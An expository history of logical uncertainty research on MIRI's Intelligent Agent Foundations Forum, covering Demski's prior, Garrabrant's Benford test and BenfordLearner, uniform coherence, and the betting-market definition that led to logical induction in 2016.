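# Logical uncertainty on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and the road to logical induction

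## The problem of unproved statements and the forum that worked on it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what one already accepts, when one has not yet worked out which it is. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still be unsure whether a very large number is prime. Philosophers and statisticians have written about the problem since at least 1950. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on it in public posts on their own website, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. They wanted a program that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and in 2016 the work led to an algorithm called logical induction.

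### Why probability theory leaves no room for a guess

The definition of pi determines whether the sentence "digit number 10^100 of pi is a 7" is true. A short program would print the digit if it could run for long enough, but every known method would take far too long on a physical computer. For someone who has to bet on the sentence, the sensible probability is one in ten, because the digits computed so far divide about evenly among the ten values and nobody knows a shortcut to the later ones.

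Uncertainty about an unproved statement differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows a computer's algorithm but can't predict its output. If an unseen coin toss determined the input, the observer can only resolve the uncertainty by looking at the coin. If the observer also knows the input but hasn't done the calculation, they can resolve it by thinking.

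Probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the calculation. Under its rules, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, the probability that the digit is a 7 must be at least the probability that 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives the negation probability 1 and the original sentence probability 0. Neither case allows a probability of one in ten. The theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, an assumption called logical omniscience.

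An obvious repair is to apply the rule only once someone has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this still doesn't settle what probability the sentence should have in the meantime.

MIRI's interest came from its work on the safety of future AI systems. The institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes a box containing an elaborate mechanism that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard theory lets a reasoner be unsure which mechanism the box contains, but not where the ball will come out once it knows the mechanism. Yet any system that weighs the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software has this second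 kind of uncertainty, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what would make its reasoning trustworthy. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives a smaller example, in which a program has to choose between two sorting methods for a particular set of data. It could find out which is faster by running both, but then there would be no point in choosing.

### Coherent assignments and Demski's prior

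Logicians already had a theory of probabilities for sentences, though it answered a neighbouring question. Fix a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent assignment, in the definition that Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, use, is a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 such that

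- P(φ) = 1 for every provable φ,
- P(φ) = 0 for every refutable φ,
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The first two conditions fix the probability of the digit sentence at 0 or 1. Only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have other probabilities, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent theory of this strength has such sentences. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over all the ways of completing the theory, each of which declares every sentence true or false without contradiction.

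No program can compute such an assignment, because its output would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, and no program can do that. At most, the assignment can be computably approximable, meaning that some program takes a stage n and a sentence φ, prints a number M_n(φ), and for each φ these numbers converge to P(φ) as n grows. Even this requirement rules out an attractive assignment that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined in 2013. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in the same year that no program approximates it.

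Demski had already found one that a program can approximate. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds a random theory one sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar, which picks each symbol with some fixed probability, so that a short sentence tends to come up more often than a long one.
2. If the sentence contradicts itself or the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
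3. Go back to the first step, and never stop.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among those kept. A provable sentence has probability 1, because it cannot contradict a consistent collection and an endless run of draws is bound to produce it. A refutable sentence is never kept, so its probability is 0. If A implies B, then P(B) is at least P(A), because once A is kept, nothing consistent with A can rule out B, and B is eventually kept too. Whether a sentence that the axioms leave open is kept depends on which sentences the grammar happens to produce first.

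No program can run this process exactly, because no general procedure confirms that a collection of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation works in rounds. To estimate the probability of A, round t starts with an empty collection and adds randomly drawn sentences one at a time. After each draw, the program searches for a contradiction for t units of time and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the collection contains A or its negation, and the program records which. Round t + 1 repeats the process with a slightly longer search. A long enough search finds any contradiction, so rounds with an undetected contradiction become rarer, and the share of rounds that end with A converges to P(A).

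But with the digit of pi, the sentence and its negation can both pass the check until the search is long enough to include the calculation of the digit. Until then, the estimate depends largely on which of the two the grammar tends to produce first, and no step in the procedure counts how often 7s occur. Demski saw some merit in how the procedure works at this stage, because it treats a sentence whose proof is too long for the search just like an unprovable one, and estimates its probability from its fit with the evidence, using whatever connections the search has found. He did not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience.

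The same weakness affects any coherent assignment defined as the limit of a program's answers, because a limit does not depend on any finite number of early terms. Suppose we alter a program that approximates such an assignment so that, for a sentence of k symbols, it replaces its first 10^(10^k) answers with 0.99. The altered program still approximates the same assignment, but for as long as anyone could wait, it gives a 99% probability to each of the ten possible values of the digit. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) put the objection in terms of proofs, noting that an approximation may give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it proves the theorem. Requiring probability 1 by stage n for every theorem with a proof of length n or less does not help, because by then the proof is available and the guess no longer matters.

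Around the start of 2015, MIRI regarded the question as open. The abstract in its *New report* (2015), published that January, read, "No satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists". Soares and Fallenstein judged neither Demski's prior nor a later one by Christiano fully satisfactory, partly because it was unclear which properties such a prior should have.

### From a Los Angeles meet-up to a public forum

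Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, changed the question after coming to it from outside the institute. His *History of the Development of Logical Induction* describes his work in 2013 on a distribution over completions of a theory. He repeatedly looked for sets of sentences whose probabilities should have summed to one but did not, and adjusted them to bring the total closer to one. In December 2013 he explained the proposal to Demski. Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem, but Garrabrant knew him only as a clever regular at the local meet-up for readers of the website LessWrong. Demski replied that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant later agreed, and added that Demski's was better.

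In April 2014 the two started the first MIRIx group, a local circle for work on MIRI's problems, to study logical uncertainty and this proposal in particular. They abandoned the proposal when they noticed that an observation could drastically lower a sentence's probability in a way they found unacceptable. They still presented it to Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano when they visited MIRI that August. At some point the group discussed the probability that a very late digit is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the Los Angeles group a new project, which he called the Benford test. It tests whether a program learns the right frequency for sentences it has no time to check. The group failed at it for about six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, which he described as "really hacky and ugly", and asked MIRI for a summer job to write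 it up. MIRI made him a contractor instead.

MIRI opened its forum to the public in the same month, on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin had worked on the code, according to the launch notice on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*. Many early users came from LessWrong or a closed email group on decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, lists logical uncertainty among the topics MIRI had in mind. Only full members could write posts, but others could make an account and submit links to work they had put elsewhere.

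On the first day of discussion, a commenter under the LessWrong notice objected to the narrow scope, arguing that designs which assume unlimited computing power would have little bearing on real systems and that theory usually advances alongside engineering. A researcher doing work for MIRI answered that the unlimited version of a problem is easier, and that it is hard to say much about the practical version without first making progress on the unlimited one. Logical uncertainty is difficult because computation is limited, so it was one of the problems for which the forum could not ignore those limits, even if its algorithms would turn out to be far from practical.

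At Garrabrant's first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, the organisers set aside time for writing forum posts. Posting did a lot to help him stay motivated while he did the research and wrote the paper. His posts from this period record attempts and failures as well as results.

The site lasted until 2018. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* says it was replaced because its design made it hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join, and because the field had grown beyond the one approach in its name. Habryka (2018) wrote *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* for the LessWrong team, which built the successor. The new site opened on 29 October 2018, and the team arranged with MIRI to import all the old posts and forward the old addresses.

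### Judging a program by harder and harder questions

Garrabrant called his approach asymptotic logical uncertainty. Most earlier proposals had kept some reduced form of logical omniscience, which is attractive because one can prove theorems about a reasoner whose beliefs obey fixed laws. Work on coherent assignments keeps omniscience for everything the axioms can settle. A later proposal by Gaifman, which Demski describes, limits it to a finite set of sentences and requires consistency only along deductions that stay inside the set. Garrabrant instead looked for provable good behaviour in what a program does if it runs forever.

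Any program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give probability 1 to each provable sentence and 0 to each refutable one, however bad its earlier guesses were. A test that allows unlimited time on a single sentence therefore can't distinguish good guesses from bad ones, so the questions must get harder as the program gets more time. Garrabrant and colleagues number all the sentences φ_1, φ_2, and so on, and require the program, given N, to print its probability for φ_N within a time limit that depends on N. They then look at its answers along an infinite sequence of sentences.

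Suppose, as a simplified example, that at stage n the program has n² steps and faces the sentence "the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7". With known methods it can never finish the calculation in time, and a good program's answers should converge to 1/10. A program that assigns 1/2 to every sentence until it finds a proof fails here, although with enough time it would be right about each individual sentence. The criterion is still a limit and still doesn't constrain any finite number of answers, but the answers that count are now all guesses made before a proof is available.

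The older problem can be expressed in the new framework by restating each sentence. A program that gives one answer per sentence cannot revise its answer for a sentence ψ. But "not not ψ" is equivalent to ψ and comes later in the numbering, as do the versions with four negations, six, and so on. Each version has a longer time limit than the one before. A post in Garrabrant's forum series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, uses these restatements to define approximation. The program approximates a coherent assignment P if, for every ψ, its answers along this list converge to P(ψ).

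The same post asks whether one program could both learn the right frequencies on hard sequences and converge to a coherent assignment. The two demands do not conflict. Frequencies concern only sentences that the axioms settle, and on those a program that gets the frequencies right already converges to 1 or 0 along the list of restatements. The program must still be made to converge on the sentences that the axioms leave open. No procedure can tell in general which kind a sentence belongs to, so the program cannot simply run one method on the first kind and another on the second. The post also suggests a stronger demand, uniform coherence, which would require the probabilities to respect logical relations as they converge, not only in the limit.

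## Two tests for good guesses and the algorithms that passed each

### The first digits of huge powers of three

The Benford test is named after Benford's law, which gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as log10(1 + 1/d) in many naturally occurring collections. About 30% of such numbers begin with a 1, 18% with a 2 and 5% with a 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law, and the test uses powers of 3 that are too large to compute. They have the form 3↑^n 3, where n is the number of arrows. With one arrow the number is 3^3, or 27. With two it is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

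A program passes the Benford test if it answers within its time limit and its probability for the sentence "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" converges to log10(2), about 0.30103, as n grows. A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code, so the generalised Benford test requires the correct limit on every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin.

The hard part is to define "look like". A sequence that is true at every third place has a frequency of 1/3, but a good program would spot the rule and answer 0 or 1. So a definition has to exclude every shortcut that a fast program could find. A set S of sentence numbers is an irreducible pattern with probability p if the axioms settle every sentence in it, some program recognises its members within the time limit T(N), and there is a constant c such that

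|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for every m ≥ 3 and every program W that picks out at least m members of S within the same time limit. Here r(m, W) is the share of provable sentences among the first m that W picks, and k(W) is the length of W in bits.

The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running average of coin tosses strays from its expected value. For a real coin, some c works with probability 1, and no bound that shrinks faster in m would hold. Between m = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, the factor √(log log m) / √m falls from about 0.015 to 0.0016. The bound includes the factor k(W) because there are so many long programs that some select a lopsided subset by luck. In the proof, at most 2^(2^(j+1)) programs have between 2^j and 2^(j+1) bits, and each violates the bound with probability at most ε^(2^j), where a larger c makes ε smaller.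 The probability that any program violates the bound is therefore at most the sum of (4ε)^(2^j) over all j, which goes to 0 as ε does.

The test assumes that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern, which nobody has proved. Anyone who doubts the assumption can substitute another fast-growing sequence. Garrabrant's first version used a different family of huge numbers, the Ackermann numbers. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns*, he changed it because some Ackermann numbers are powers of 10, which always begin with a 1 and had to count as exceptions.

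### Why copying old guesses goes wrong

The first attempt at the test adapted Solomonoff induction, a theory that predicts the next item in a sequence by averaging over all programs that reproduce the items so far, with more weight on shorter programs. Write the truth values of the sentences as a string of bits, with a 1 for each provable sentence. Unrestricted Solomonoff induction would settle on the program that searches for proofs, which is far too slow. The version that Garrabrant posted in June 2015 therefore limits running time:

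1. To predict bit N, compute the first n bits outright, for some n much smaller than N.
2. Draw random programs, short ones more often than long ones, until one of them quickly reproduces all n bits. The programs may toss coins.
3. Run that program to get a guess for bit N. The chance that the guess is a 1 is the method's probability for sentence N.

There was good reason to expect this to work. If a program does well in general but uses the wrong frequency on the Benford sentences, it can be patched to answer 1 with probability log10(2) on those sentences, with no other changes. The patched program is longer, so the method draws it less often. But its advantage on the Benford sentences grows without limit, and should eventually outweigh any fixed penalty for length.

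The flaw is that step 2 selects programs for getting all the bits right together. Garrabrant's July post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* shows the damage on a made-up sequence. Suppose that computing a bit f(n) takes 2^n steps, and that no faster method predicts it better than a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/3. Define a sequence E by

- E(2k) = f(2k),
- E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k),

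where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program has k² steps to predict E(k). At even places the right probability is 1/3. At odd places it is 2 · (1/3) · (2/3) = 4/9, because either input may be the one that equals 1.

At place 10^k, which is even, a program has 10^(2k) steps, more than enough to compute f(2k+1), and it has already guessed E(2k+1). If f(2k+1) is 0, then E(2k+1) and E(10^k) are equal, so a program that gives them different answers must get one wrong. If f(2k+1) is 1, the two bits differ, and the program has to reverse its old guess. The surviving programs therefore copy or reverse a guess that was 1 with probability 4/9, and their probability for E(10^k) switches between 4/9 and 5/9. The right value is still 1/3, since the old guess contained no information about f(10^k).

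The method can't recover because a program that guesses afresh at place 10^k has to guess right twice, while one that copies or reverses has to guess right only once. If E(10^k) is 1, the program with the correct probability of 1/3 is only a third as likely as its rival to get both bits right. If E(10^k) is 0, it is two thirds as likely. Its relative chance of surviving is multiplied by one of these factors at every power of ten, so it goes to zero.

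In the comments on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Demski found a gap in Garrabrant's June illustration, which had used the Benford sentences themselves. The illustration involved an early sentence a, a much later sentence b, and a linking sentence "a if and only if b", which should get probability 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. Garrabrant argued that programs would later fit their answer on b to their guess about the link, and so give b a probability of 0.58 or 0.42. Demski pointed out that a program could store its answer on a and use it when guessing the link. It would then answer 1 on b with probability 0.301, rather than 0.58 or 0.42. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that the links also behave like coin tosses and that the method would now get those wrong. He then repaired the example by leaving the early sentences out of the sequence, so that programs had no answer to store. Demski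 accepted this version, but said it was "still not a proof".

Demski also explained why a heavier penalty on program length would not help. A program can use extra bits to store particular answers instead of tossing coins for them, and one stored answer may help with many later questions. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also prevent learning.

Garrabrant had no proof that the method fails the full Benford test, only the argument for restricted sequences. He said that it passes a weak version, in which every bit outside the Benford sentences is 0, but he had not written up the proof. One commenter doubted this because a different bad program might lead at every stage, even if each one eventually lost. Garrabrant answered that a single program choosing at random among those bad programs would then also beat the Benford frequency, which the assumption about the sentences rules out.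 A later post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, proposes recomputing all the guesses with the same amount of time, so that none has to agree with a less informed one, but it offers no positive results.

### BenfordLearner and the choice of a reference class

When Garrabrant posted the failed method, he already had the algorithm he had found in March. He called it BenfordLearner on the forum, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the write-up that September. BenfordLearner estimates a sentence's probability from the record of similar sentences, much as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the record of similar drivers, rather than selecting programs for a long run of correct answers. Most of its work is deciding which sentences count as similar.

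Given N, the algorithm tries each candidate probability P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate it goes through pairs of programs X and Y, each at most log N bits long and each accepting N within the time limit. X stands for a reference class that contains sentence N. Y stands for a possible objection, a class that also contains sentence N and might have a different frequency where it overlaps with X. The algorithm lists the earlier sentences that belong to both classes and searches for a proof or refutation of each in turn, stopping at the first one it cannot settle in T(N) steps. Let Q be the number it has settled and F the share of those that are provable. The pair's score is

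B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ),

where K is the length of a program in bits. The algorithm finds the lowest score that any X achieves against each Y, takes the highest of these values over all Y, and prints the P for which the result is smallest.

The first term in the score penalises complicated reference classes, because with enough bits one can construct a class with almost any frequency. The second term is a rearrangement of the bound for irreducible patterns. It stays small as long as F differs from P by no more than the frequency of heads in a series of coin flips would differ from the coin's probability of heads. A candidate P therefore scores well if, for every objection Y, some simple class X has a frequency close to P on the overlap.

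Garrabrant and colleagues prove convergence by using the true pattern in each of the two roles in turn. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it.

- Let X be Z, and let P be the candidate just below p. Whatever Y is, the overlap is a subset of S that a fast program can pick out, so its frequency stays within the bound. The score never exceeds a constant C, however large N becomes.
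- Let Y be Z, and let P differ from p by at least some fixed ε. Any X with C bits or more already scores at least C. Only finitely many shorter programs remain. For each that still accepts N, the frequency on the overlap approaches p while Q grows, so the second term eventually passes C.

For large enough N, every candidate that differs from p by ε or more loses to the candidate closest to p. The answers on S therefore converge to p, so BenfordLearner passes the Benford test if the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern.

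The running time is on the order of T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). The factor of N⁴ comes from about N candidates, at most about N programs for each of X and Y, and up to N earlier sentences, and each simulation takes about T(N) · log T(N) steps. In the AGI-16 conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues say that this is too slow to be useful and that the purpose was to show that a program can have the property at all. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* later proved a version of the same result for Vanessa Kosoy's optimal predictors.

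Counting only the sentences before the first unsettled one prevents a bias. If proofs of the true sentences in a class tend to be shorter than refutations of the false ones, most of the sentences settled at any given moment will be true, whatever the real frequency. But a single undecidable sentence in the class stops the count for good. According to *Benford Test with Gaps*, every method known at the time for passing the test relied on stopping this way, which seemed to get in the way of coherence. Nobody knew whether BenfordLearner's answers even converge along the list of restatements of a sentence that the axioms leave open.

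### Uniform coherence

Frequencies don't help with another kind of pattern, the logical relationships between claims. MIRI gives the example of two claims about one program, that it prints an odd number and that it prints an even number. A good reasoner should see, before running the program, that the claims can't both be true, and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1. An approximation to a coherent assignment may not do so until the program has finished.

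In August 2015 Garrabrant turned his suggestion of uniform coherence into a definition. The 2016 paper *Inductive Coherence* states it for sequences of sentences that a program can print in order, reaching the nth sentence in a time polynomial in n. M_n(φ) is again the approximation's answer at stage n, and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The conditions are:

1. The probability of a contradiction goes to zero: M_n(⊥) → 0.
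2. If each φ_n provably implies φ_(n+1), then M_n(φ_n) converges.
3. If for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) → 1.

In each condition the sentence changes along with the stage, so the program can't wait for a proof. If every φ_n is a theorem, then exactly one of φ_n, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so the third and first conditions together give M_n(φ_n) → 1, even if the proofs grow much faster than n. The August post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* applies this to sentences saying that Peano arithmetic yields no contradiction in proofs up to a certain length, which increases with n. Each is provable by checking finitely many proofs. Their probabilities must therefore go to 1 as n grows, although the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which its axioms can't prove, may keep a lower probability.

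Other relations follow from these conditions. If φ_n and ψ_n are provably equivalent, applying the third condition to φ_n, not-φ_n and ⊥, then to ψ_n, not-φ_n and ⊥, and subtracting shows that M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n) goes to 0. In an infinite list of sentences of which at most one can be true, the statement "one of the first n is true" implies the same statement for n + 1. Its probability therefore converges by the second condition, so the probability of the nth sentence must go to 0. If the sentences are held fixed as n grows, the three conditions give ordinary coherence in the limit.

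The conditions limit how many stages pass before the program responds to a pattern, but not how long each stage takes. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for exponential time or worse, whereas the Benford test limits the time for every answer.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

When Garrabrant posted the definition, he did not know whether any program satisfied it. In 2014, he, Fallenstein and Demski had already developed one that did, a variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences kept so far, the process keeps all of it; otherwise, it discards the program.

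As with the original prior, a program can only approximate this process. Stage n draws 2^n random programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and rejects a list if it finds a contradiction with a proof of length 2^n or less, or if some sentence and its negation would each lead to such a contradiction. M_n(φ) is the probability that φ ends up among the sentences kept. Computing it directly means averaging over every possible draw of 2^n strings of 2^n bits each, and at stage 5 there are already 2^1024 possible draws.

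The proof that the variant is uniformly coherent is mainly Fallenstein's. The argument for the third condition uses a program W that prints "exactly one of φ_1, ψ_1 and χ_1 is true", then the same statement for φ_2, ψ_2 and χ_2, and so on. W has a fixed length, so each draw produces it with the same positive probability, and enough draws will almost certainly produce it. Everything W prints is a theorem, so it can fail the check only if the sentences already kept contradict the axioms, and a long enough search exposes any such contradiction. At late stages the collection therefore almost certainly contains W's nth statement, even if its proof is far too long to find.

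The 2^n draws also almost certainly include both of the single sentences φ_n and not-φ_n. A program that prints one of them needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 · log2(n) bits to specify n, so each draw produces it with probability at least a constant divided by n². The check adds exactly one of the two to the collection. The same holds for ψ_n and χ_n. Since the collection also contains W's statement, it includes exactly one of the three unnegated sentences, and their probabilities add up to 1 in the limit.

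The first condition holds because the check rejects an outright contradiction. The second holds because, in any complete theory, a sequence in which each sentence implies the next switches from false to true at most once. For each possible switching point, some program prints the sequence with the sentences before that point negated. In any one completed theory, exactly one of these programs prints only true sentences, and the approximation eventually accepts it. M_n(φ_n) therefore converges to the probability that the switch happens at some point.

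The proof does not carry over to the original Demski prior. That prior could accept everything W prints by drawing the sentence "everything W prints is true", but it might first draw "W prints at least one false sentence". This second sentence is consistent with the axioms if they prove each sentence W prints but cannot prove that all of them are true. Once the process has kept it, it must discard the first. The variant may also accept the sentence about W's error, but it can still accept W, because that sentence contradicts no finite set of the sentences W prints. The resulting theory contains both the claim that W errs somewhere and every sentence W prints. Logicians can make sense of such a theory by placing the error at a "nonstandard" step, one that comes after every ordinary whole number. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* names the ability to give positive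 probability to certain infinite lists of sentences as the variant's key advance.

Uniform coherence does not determine what probability to give each possible value of the 10^n-th digit of pi. For each n, the axioms prove that the digit has exactly one of ten values, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1 in the limit. But a program could satisfy all three conditions of uniform coherence while always giving the digit 7 a probability of 0.9. BenfordLearner would learn to give each value a probability of 1/10 if these sentences form an irreducible pattern, but on other sequences its probabilities may violate even simple implications. In April 2016 MIRI reported that the methods for either problem did not seem to help with the other.

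## A betting market that passes both tests

### Forecasters that can abstain

Garrabrant wanted one algorithm that would pass both tests, and hoped the search would lead to something less hacky than BenfordLearner. At a seminar in Berkeley in November 2015, he presented a cleaner way to pass the Benford test. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, it used "sleeping experts", a set of hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences but can abstain on any day. A hypothesis that contains only the right frequency for the Benford sentences can assign probabilities to those and abstain on the rest. The time-limited version of Solomonoff induction could not use such a specialized hypothesis.

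Garrabrant noticed that a hypothesis can also abstain by repeating the group's combined forecast, if it has access to that forecast. The day's result then doesn't count for or against the hypothesis.

In December he started full time at MIRI and devised a stronger version of the Benford test, which the new algorithm failed. He found a way to pass it in January 2016, using a lemma that his colleague Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose.

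### Predicting long before the answers arrive

A program that predicts mathematical sentences may have to make billions of predictions before it can check an early one. For example, the sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block says that the same very late digit of pi is even. A forecaster who can't compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 1/2. But the fourth block makes up 90% of the first 1,111 sentences, so at least 90% of them are true or at least 90% are false. After a long block, an adviser who always says 0.9 will look much better or much worse than the sensible forecaster, depending on whether that block was true or false.

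In *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant reduced the difficulty to two advisers. A program M predicts an infinite string of bits, but when it gives its probability for bit n, it has seen only a much shorter initial part of the string. One adviser always gives a 1 the probability 2/3, and the other always says 1/3. M's deficit against an adviser after n bits is the sum of

log(a_i / m_i)

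over those bits, where a_i and m_i are the probabilities that the adviser and M gave to the actual value of bit i. M fails if its deficit against either adviser goes to infinity. Garrabrant conjectured that every program fails on some string. It is easy to keep up with one adviser by switching permanently to 2/3 once that has done well enough. But a string could provoke the switch and then contain 1s only a third of the time for ever after.

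János Kramár disproved the conjecture in the comments. His program works in blocks, each far longer than everything before it. It begins by predicting 1/3 + ε and sets a limit on its deficit against the 1/3 adviser. For each block it chooses ε so small that even a block of nothing but 0s would use up only about half of what remains below the limit. There are two cases:

- If at most 2/5 of the bits in a block are 1s, predicting 1/3 beats predicting 2/3 by at least (log 2)/5 per bit. The block is long enough for this to wipe out any earlier deficit against the 2/3 adviser.
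- If at least 2/5 are 1s, the extra ε pays off, and the distance between the deficit and its limit grows by about a tenth.

If blocks of the first kind keep coming, the deficit against the 2/3 adviser keeps falling below zero while the deficit against the 1/3 adviser stays under its limit. If they stop, the deficit against the 1/3 adviser eventually falls below zero. The program then predicts slightly less than 2/3 and repeats the process with the advisers' roles swapped, so neither deficit can go to infinity.

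Later comments extended the method to any countable list of constant advisers, but also showed that it can't be extended much further. It already fails for two advisers who predict 1/2 − 1/(n+3) and 1/2 + 1/(n+3), because for any program there is a string on which it falls behind one of them without limit.

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied the problem mainly for randomly generated sequences. They showed that even an optimal forecaster's average regret, its shortfall against the best available forecaster, might not go to zero. They therefore compared forecasters only on sparse subsequences, in which the answer to each prediction arrives before the next prediction is made. If the answers for a block arrive only after the block has ended, such a subsequence contains at most one sentence from each block, so the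 long runs disappear. Their algorithm converges to the probabilities that someone who knew the random process would give, but they could prove only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

### The step in February 2016

In April 2016 MIRI announced this paper together with *Inductive Coherence*, presenting them as solutions to two separate subproblems and asking, "Can we get one algorithm that satisfies both properties at once?" Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the answer to that February, when he noticed on his walk to work that both tests were special cases of one condition. Suppose a gambler with finite starting wealth sees a program's probabilities each day and can bet at those odds whenever they like. One kind of gambler can win without limit if the program fails the Benford test, and another kind can if its probabilities do not become coherent in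 the limit.

Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. Taylor suggested requiring the size of each bet to vary continuously with the probabilities, and the same day she and Garrabrant showed that some market withstands every gambler of this kind. They also checked that these gamblers were enough to enforce both properties. The group spent the next six months tidying the theory, but the first version already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. For much of that time they were unsure whether to make the result public. This would explain why the April announcement still called the problem open, although Garrabrant does not say so. The paper on logical induction came out in September 2016.

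A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti used such bets to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. This requirement is too strict for mathematical sentences, because a bookmaker who has worked out a proof can take money from anyone who hasn't. Hacking in 1967 and the philosopher Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker one. A second difficulty is that a bet on an open conjecture may never pay out, since nobody may ever prove or refute it. In their definition, Garrabrant and his co-authors deal with the first difficulty by limiting the gambler's computing time, and with the second by valuing bets before they are settled.

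### What counts as beating the market

The definition has five parts.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, and so on, one for each day. P_n(φ) is a rational number between 0 and 1. It is both the program's probability for φ on day n and the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

A deductive process is a computable sequence D_1, D_2, and so on, of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. For example, D_n might be the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters.

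A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that it never makes both φ and not-φ true. A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible. For instance, until the deductive process settles the 10^100-th digit of pi, some plausible worlds can have the wrong digit.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that set how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The amounts can depend on all prices through the current day, but only through continuous formulas built from addition, multiplication, maxima and a restricted form of division. A trader is efficient if an algorithm can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

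The cash and shares a trader holds at the end of each day have a value in each world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficient trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the result, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition.

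Suppose a market prices both φ and not-φ at 0.60 every day. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20. Repeating the sale every day earns unlimited profit without risk, even if nobody ever finds out whether φ is true. To keep the strategy continuous, the trader can set the number of shares it sells of each to the amount by which the prices' sum exceeds 1. Here that is 0.2 shares, for a profit of $0.04 a day, which still adds up without limit.

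The same method also values shares in sentences that never pay out. If a trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, the total cost is $5. Once the deductive process includes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ.

Suppose the market prices the Benford sentences at 0.50, while 30.1% of them are true. Selling a share brings in $0.50 and costs $0.301 on average, a gain of about $0.20. But a trader who sells a share of a new sentence every day may still fail to exploit the market. If the deductive process settles the nth sentence on day 2^n, then by day 1,024 it has settled only ten of the 1,024 sentences the trader has sold. There may be a plausible world in which the other 1,014 are all true and the trader has lost $507 on them. The worst-case loss grows without limit as the days pass.

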